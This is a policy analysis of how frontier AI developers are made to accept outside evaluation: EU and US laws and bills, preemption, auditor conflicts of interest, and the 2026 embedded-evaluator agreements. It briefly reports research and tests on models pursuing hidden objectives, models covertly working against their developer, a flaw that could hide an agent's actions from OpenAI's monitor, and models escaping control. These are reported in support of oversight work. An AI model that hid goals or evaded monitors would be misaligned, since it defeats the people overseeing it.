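The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act does not require outside testing, but the Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply, commits them to using qualified independent evaluators. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found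 nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it means that a shortage of evaluators can leave a model without outside evaluation.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. The licensing rules are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, so even if an IVO were licensed the day the rules came out, developers would have about a year and a half before they had to hire one. If no IVO qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

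American state laws have so far focused on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to explain how they use outside assessors but do not require them to hire any. California has also legislated on the assessors themselves, in SB 813 and AB 1405. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on 2 June 2026, argues that Congress should build on SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. It lists a yearly outside audit among the minimum elements of a federal law.

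The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. The draft's *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes licensed IVOs that would check both whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the checks would happen every six months. The July bill splits the two checks between the auditor and the IVO and reserves the IVO for the largest companies.

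| Measure | Who is covered | Outside check | Who receives the findings | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk | Outside evaluation for signatories, with exceptions | European Commission's AI Office | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None required; developers disclose how they use assessors | The public | None |
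| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Licensed IVO every six months | CAISI; state attorneys general who ask | Injunctions against violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Three tiers by computing and money | Yearly audit; IVO report every six months for the largest | Under Secretary; redacted version to the public | Commerce Secretary's emergency order |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | CAISI test before release; yearly audit; periodic technical assessments | CAISI; the public | None |
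| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | Regular review by registered evaluators | Commerce Department, within 72 hours if a risk is imminent | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

OpenAI's plan is the only one of the American proposals that ties an outside test directly to a release. CAISI would examine the most capable models first, once it had enough staff and expertise, and recommend changes by a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. That protects companies from an unlimited wait, but it also lets Congress weaken the test by underfunding CAISI.

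### A duty to be tested and a power to stop a release

A testing requirement obliges a company to give the tester access, while a power to stop a release lets the government block it. A law can create either without the other. OpenAI's blueprint, for example, would make testing compulsory but leave every release decision to the developer.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 requires neither outside testing nor audits. It is the basis for the government's unpublished review framework, but Roll Call (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary, so the order does not oblige developers to offer a model before release.

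Ten days later, on 12 June, the government showed that it could stop a model anyway. Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of restrictions under US export control law, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the episode as Washington forcing the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The US therefore had a voluntary system for examining models and a separate power to take them off the market, under a law written mainly to control exports.

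The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could also act without a referral.

Before a provisional order, the developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. One provisional order followed by one final order could therefore stop a model for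 up to 135 days.

These limits matter, but they might not prevent a repeat of June. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, and the Secretary would not have to publish provisional orders. Congress would get a copy of any order within three days. An 18-day halt could still begin and end under a provisional order that no judge had reviewed and the public had never read.

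The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the limit applies only to restrictions made for that reason, officials who restricted a model mainly to keep its technology from foreigners could argue that the procedure did not apply.

Under Anthropic's draft, which the company circulated privately in Congress in October, a model could be halted only if the Commerce Department first persuaded a federal judge in Washington, D.C. No other agency could suspend a model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and pass the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design after what happened in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank,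 called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

A judge protects a company better against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but an official can act faster. How much speed matters depends on the danger. If a model runs only on the company's own servers, a government order to switch it off can still help days after release, but no order can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

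### The case for compulsion

The main argument for a mandate is that competition makes safety promises expensive to keep. Suppose (again with invented figures) that two developers each value the safety benefit of an outside test at $50 million. The test costs $20 million and delays a release by a month. A company that tests alone would also lose $200 million in sales to its rival, so it skips the test because the total cost of $220 million exceeds the benefit. If the law makes both companies test and wait, neither loses sales to the other. Each pays $20 million for a $50 million benefit, so both are better off than if neither had tested.

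This could explain why some developers ask for regulation. OpenAI argues in its blueprint that the world needs more than voluntary commitments and that no single company should decide the pace of AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has named third-party auditing as an idea that both large developers and safety advocates support. The developers' support is some evidence that the costs are bearable, though a large company might also welcome rules that burden its smaller rivals.

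Financial commitments add to the pressure to release models. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. A company that owes roughly $414 billion whether or not it releases a model will find a long pause very costly. The article also argues that courts and insurers can compensate people after an ordinary industrial accident but not after a catastrophe, so liability alone is not enough and legal safeguards must be in place beforehand. This supports a power to stop a model more directly than it supports audits.

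The equal-cost argument depends on the rule covering all the serious competitors. The FRONTIER Act applies to any company operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so its terms would cover a Chinese developer that sells its models in the United States. But a fine would be much harder to collect from a developer with no American assets. American companies would then bear a cost that some of their rivals avoid. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, since much of the competition is between American companies.

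### Objections to compulsion

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The FRONTIER Act supports his point because it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" approaches, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI, and gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments.

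His objection is much stronger against the IVO's assessment than against the yearly audit. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing how to weigh benefits against catastrophe. Congress could start with compliance audits and add judgements of adequacy as methods improve. Waiting for a full standard before requiring anything would slow that improvement, because assessors learn which measures work partly by carrying out assessments.

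Critics also worry that outside checks will delay useful products. Under the FRONTIER Act, neither the yearly audit nor the IVO's regular report holds up a release, so the objection applies mainly to the act's emergency orders. It is a stronger objection to compulsory testing before release. OpenAI's deadline addresses it but allows some models to be released untested. A compromise would be to extend the deadline once if CAISI could name the test it still had to finish, though none of the proposals includes this.

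Small companies have less to fear from the FRONTIER Act than the general debate suggests. A developer that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years does not need an audit, and one that only builds products on somebody else's model is generally not a frontier developer. But once the law has been in force for a year, a new company that grows into the "large" tier has only 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor, while its established rivals will have had much longer to prepare. A longer grace period would ease this, but it would also leave a fast-growing developer unaudited for longer as its models become dangerous.

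The objection about false assurance is harder to answer. Customers and officials may relax after a favourable report, even though it shows only that the assessors found nothing. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to describe its methods and any limits on its access, which helps careful readers. But developers can redact the public version to protect trade secrets, security or their risk-prevention mechanisms, and the redacted passages may be the ones that show how thorough the assessment was. The Under Secretary can review a redaction if a federal or state official complains that it goes too far. An imperfect outside report is still better than the present system, in which companies largely assess themselves and choose what to publish, as long as nobody treats the report as a certificate of safety.

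### Preemption of state law

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. A weak federal mandate that overrode stronger state rules could therefore leave the public with less protection than no federal mandate.

The Great American AI Act draft would have preempted, for three years, any state law specifically aimed at the development of AI models. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO trade union federation were among the groups that scrutinised its preemption clause (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One signatory, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told a panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

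The FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause but dropped the end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. They would keep their general laws, their rules for people and companies that use AI, and their protections for children. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

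The word "new" is ambiguous. It could cover only duties that states add after the bill becomes law, or any duty that goes beyond the federal ones, including those already in state law. The summary suggests the second reading. The clause has no delayed start, but developers would have at least a year before they needed a federal framework or audit. Under the second reading, states might be unable to enforce their own framework rules during that time, even though the federal ones had not yet begun.

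On 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns the clause into "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws that protect people more than the federal law would stay in force, and weaker ones would be preempted. This removes most of the objection, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires one audit a year and full publication, while the federal law requires two assessments a year and allows redactions. The state law requires more disclosure but less frequent review. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by telling courts to compare individual duties instead of whole laws.

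A federal floor would deny the industry much of what it expected from preemption. Schruers argues that companies need one consistent national approach and that conflicting state rules cost small businesses the most. His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a few audit rules for the largest developers would cost.

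The developers' positions are more mixed. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate if there is no strong federal law. Its October draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong law, which its critics dispute.

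The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld certain broadband funds from states whose AI laws it considered "onerous". In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado rewrote its law before any court ruled on the suits against it, so the administration's pressure may have worked even though the legal question was not settled.

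### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill after the midterm elections and may go ahead without him. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. She has not released the full text.

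Other members of Congress are working on competing plans. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

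Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a strict preemption clause less likely but does not guarantee a mandate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could also veto the bill, and his administration has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

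At the panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any law would be. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session. It would require safety protocols and incident reports, and Utah lawmakers are considering whether to require audits too. The White House called the previous version "unfixable" in February, and it died in the state senate.

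## Who chooses and pays outside evaluators, and what they may publish

Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require yearly audits, a developer would hire its own auditor and, if it was large enough, its own IVO. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who examines them in voluntary reviews. An assessor who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient with it, and such leniency has done serious damage in older industries.

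### How an assessor comes to please its client

In a hypothetical case, an auditor earns $3 million a year from a client it expects to keep for another five years. If an honest but harsh report made the client leave, the auditor would lose $15 million. A lenient report might cost it $100 million in fines and lost business if a disaster exposed it, but if the chance of that is only 2%, the expected cost is $2 million. Audits can become lenient without anyone deciding to lie, because partners who give clients the benefit of the doubt keep their clients, and over time such partners make up more of the firm.

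Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate how safe the bundle was. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings arrived years later and never threatened an agency's survival. The government had certified these agencies, but that was not enough to keep them honest.

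In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it was strict. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen lost its customers. Andersen's fate should have deterred other auditors, but Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. Even fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a regulator might be just as reluctant to ban one of them.

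Reputation, however, gives auditors a reason to be strict, since a report from an auditor known to be lenient is worth little. This incentive works best when the people who rely on a report bear the losses from a bad one, as investors do, at least in part. A company that buys an AI service bears only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe, and Scholl suspects that some buyers would take light checking as a sign that the developer had concentrated on useful features.

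### The Gujarat experiment

Scandals show that auditors sometimes fail when the companies they audit choose and pay them, but not how much would change if someone else did. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured this in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

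Gujarat required many polluting factories to get a yearly audit from a private firm, which measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
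3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements (the researchers call these repeat visits "back-checks").
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Implausibly many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

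Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform did not simply replace dishonest firms with honest ones. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

The experiment introduced its changes together, so a legislator cannot tell from it whether random assignment would have worked without the back-checks, or the back-checks without random assignment.

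### What carries over to AI

The incentive problem is the part that applies most easily to AI evaluation. If a small change in who pays can make the same audit firm report honestly at one factory and falsely at another, rules requiring evaluators to have good character are unlikely to be enough.

Back-checks carry over only partly to AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke a second time and get roughly the right answer, but nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. A second team can still rerun a sample of jailbreaks, or check whether a monitor worked on the days when the auditor said it did. Regulators could also plant a flaw in a model and see whether the evaluators find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) did something similar at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to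 find it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. Such an exercise tests both an evaluator's skill and the access it receives.

The Gujarat regulator could also order a factory to close, and it tended to punish the worst offenders. That is probably why honest reports led to cleaner air and the dirtiest factories improved most. A frontier AI company, by contrast, can currently ignore an honest report on its model.

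The biggest difference is that a factory's auditor needed little from the factory except a fee and access to the site. An AI evaluator needs computing power, unreleased models, internal records and conversations with staff, and will need them all again for the next model. Even if a central fund paid the fee, the evaluator would still depend on the company's goodwill.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in autumn 2026

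On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The hardest question in agreeing terms with the evaluators was what they could publish. Amodei had said that they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its talks. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

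The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; narrow redactions |
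| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Evaluate models, attack them and check whether they behave as intended | Less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Look for signs that models covertly work against their developer | Four months; agreed models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff |
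| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has the best terms of the seven. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, an office and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

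This is the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access after the current review. A probation period is understandable when a company is showing outsiders confidential information, but it means that a new evaluator writes its first reports knowing that Anthropic will decide afterwards whether to move it to a higher tier.

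Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The difference is large, because a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can't choose a different one.

Accenture is the hardest case to reconcile with Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year and could survive losing the partnership,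 so it may not strictly "depend" on Anthropic. But Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, did not depend on Enron for its survival either, and the people who ran the Enron account still had a great deal to lose.

At OpenAI, Apollo will send six people for four months to test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, which means covertly working against their developer's intentions.
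2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo plans two reports that will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions.

The terms on staff conversations are stricter. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had ignored a monitor's alerts for a week, Apollo would need to find the alerts in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm her account before publishing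 it. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI control over the evidence that logs are least likely to contain, such as what managers knew and why they made their decisions.

METR's work at OpenAI covers one run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it will examine checkpoints and monitoring records. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.

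Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools that reveal what happens inside a model, looks more like a contractor than an assessor. Its main task is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which could make another offer.

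### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI's agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's main points come from the agreements. OpenAI can approve who joins some of the evaluators' teams, and it chooses which staff they meet. It also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, also concludes that OpenAI has not met the pledge. He still welcomes the agreements because no law forced OpenAI to sign them, and he considers the evaluators credible.

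OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to follow. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's statement that assessors will receive some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, which it says will help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". OpenAI also presents the scheme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. That is plausible because the Accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator and does not define access. Altman's promise was more specific, and the critics are right that an employee who could examine one training run and speak only to approved colleagues would not have normal access. But four months inside the company is a big improvement on the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra before its release.

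OpenAI's terms are also better than those of its own pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

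More than 100 researchers and evaluators, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out what they considered the minimum terms in an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to use several independent evaluators, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. They want redactions to be limited in time and made only to protect critical interests such as security and intellectual property. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board.

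OpenAI's selection of staff clearly fails the access condition. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to meeting it but excludes model architecture, the basic design of the network. The letter's only exception to full access is for data belonging to customers and other third parties. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to break the letter's rule against other significant business with the company.

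### A finding that readers cannot check

Two METR reviews published on 5 November show how a right to publish works in practice. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR internal data and staff interviews so METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic says this project is separate from its embedded evaluator scheme. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

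Anthropic published a risk report in August, and METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR published its review while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which was an awkward time for an evaluator to disagree with the company.

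Readers cannot check the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It lists the important evidence they could and could not discuss, but even compiling this list was difficult because describing some redactions would have revealed their content.

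Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The second reason is a serious one, because publishing details that help every developer speed up could increase the danger the safety review was meant to measure. But it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell how much each reason mattered.

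### Evaluators who take no fees

METR avoids the simplest form of the rating agencies' problem, because a company cannot threaten to stop paying it. It accepts no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, with about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

But companies can stop cooperating. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of the exercise, including a "silent exit option" for participants. METR also removed some interesting supporting details from the public version, without flagging each removal, because it judged that they were not important enough to its conclusions. That judgement may have been fair, but readers had to trust it.

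Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the industry, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the whole AI Evaluator Forum, the association of twelve organisations behind the open letter, is too close to the companies. He finds overlapping boards, former employees of the developers, and a shared dependence on donors connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on catastrophic AI risk.

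These ties are real, but their effect is less obvious than Bak-Coleman suggests. Donors who fear that AI will kill everyone have little reason to want reassuring reports, so their money might make evaluators too alarmed instead of too lenient. And people who know how to examine a frontier model have often learned it at a frontier developer. His criticism of particular rules is stronger. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that the forum's conflict-of-interest standard, AEF-1, does not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. He imagines a company offering its evaluator a job at four times their current salary in the middle of the evaluation. He also argues that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators, and it's hard to see how any voluntary standard could.

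### The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed

An evaluator also depends on employees being willing to talk to it. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

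OpenAI, however, said in a statement on X that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's reporting in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* says OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had sent that researcher disappearing messages.

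Outsiders can't tell who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for privacy. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later.

The dispute concerned model architecture, the same category of information that Anthropic withholds from METR. The researchers say they had warned colleagues that new designs could make models more capable but also harder to understand or control. If so, safety evaluators need some of the information that companies most want to keep secret. Whatever the true reason for the dismissals, an OpenAI engineer who meets an Apollo researcher now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after contact with an outsider. OpenAI could make staff less afraid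 to talk to evaluators by stating in writing what they may tell them.

### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

The remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment is for a government body to assign evaluators, preferably at random from a list of qualified ones. Evaluators would then not lose their next assignment for being strict.

Scholl notes that reformers also discussed random assignment for credit rating agencies. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a public board assign the agencies, but the final law only required a study, and issuers still choose who rates them. He also sees a drawback in random assignment, which is that an organisation that gets work by lottery has no competitive reason to invent better tests. This is true if every evaluator receives the same fee regardless of the quality of its work. But the Gujarat researchers paid auditors more for accuracy, and a regulator could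 similarly plant flaws and pay evaluators more for finding them. Competition for developers' business is also a poor way to reward better tests, since a better test finds more problems with the developer's own system.

The shortage of evaluators is a more serious difficulty. If five developers each needed a separate evaluator at the same time and only six organisations were qualified, one would be left over. A regulator could still reassign evaluators among developers, but it would struggle to drop one for bad work. Assignment would also give power to officials who may have their own reasons to favour or punish a developer. A random draw limits that power, as long as officials cannot manipulate the list of eligible evaluators.

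### Paying from a common fund

Developers could pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to their AI revenue, into a fund that pays the evaluators. An evaluator's income would then not depend on any single client, and organisations without donors like METR's could also work independently.

The United States uses part of this model in accounting. Since 2002, public companies have paid fees that fund a board to inspect audit firms, but each company still pays its own auditor directly. The fees therefore fund a kind of back-check on auditors but leave the original conflict of interest in place.

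A full levy would remove that conflict, but the industry could lobby the government to keep the fund small. Setting the rate in law for several years would make this harder. A levy also would not guarantee evaluators access, so it would help most alongside a legal duty for developers to cooperate with any evaluator the fund pays.

### Licensing the evaluators

The IVO model relies on licensing to keep private assessors honest. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described an early version in 2023, and Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, promotes a similar one. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private organisations to check for them. Developers choose their IVO. In Fathom's version, they opt in to the scheme in exchange for partial protection from lawsuits. An IVO that fails to secure the required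 outcomes can lose its licence.

Supporters expect competing IVOs to develop better tests faster than a government agency could. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also hopes the arrangement will separate technical facts from political choices. Scholl replies that a developer will pick whichever IVO meets the minimum standard most quickly and cheaply. He adds that Fathom's proposal, unlike Hadfield and Clark's, gives the IVO no meaningful penalty to impose short of dropping the client and losing its fees.

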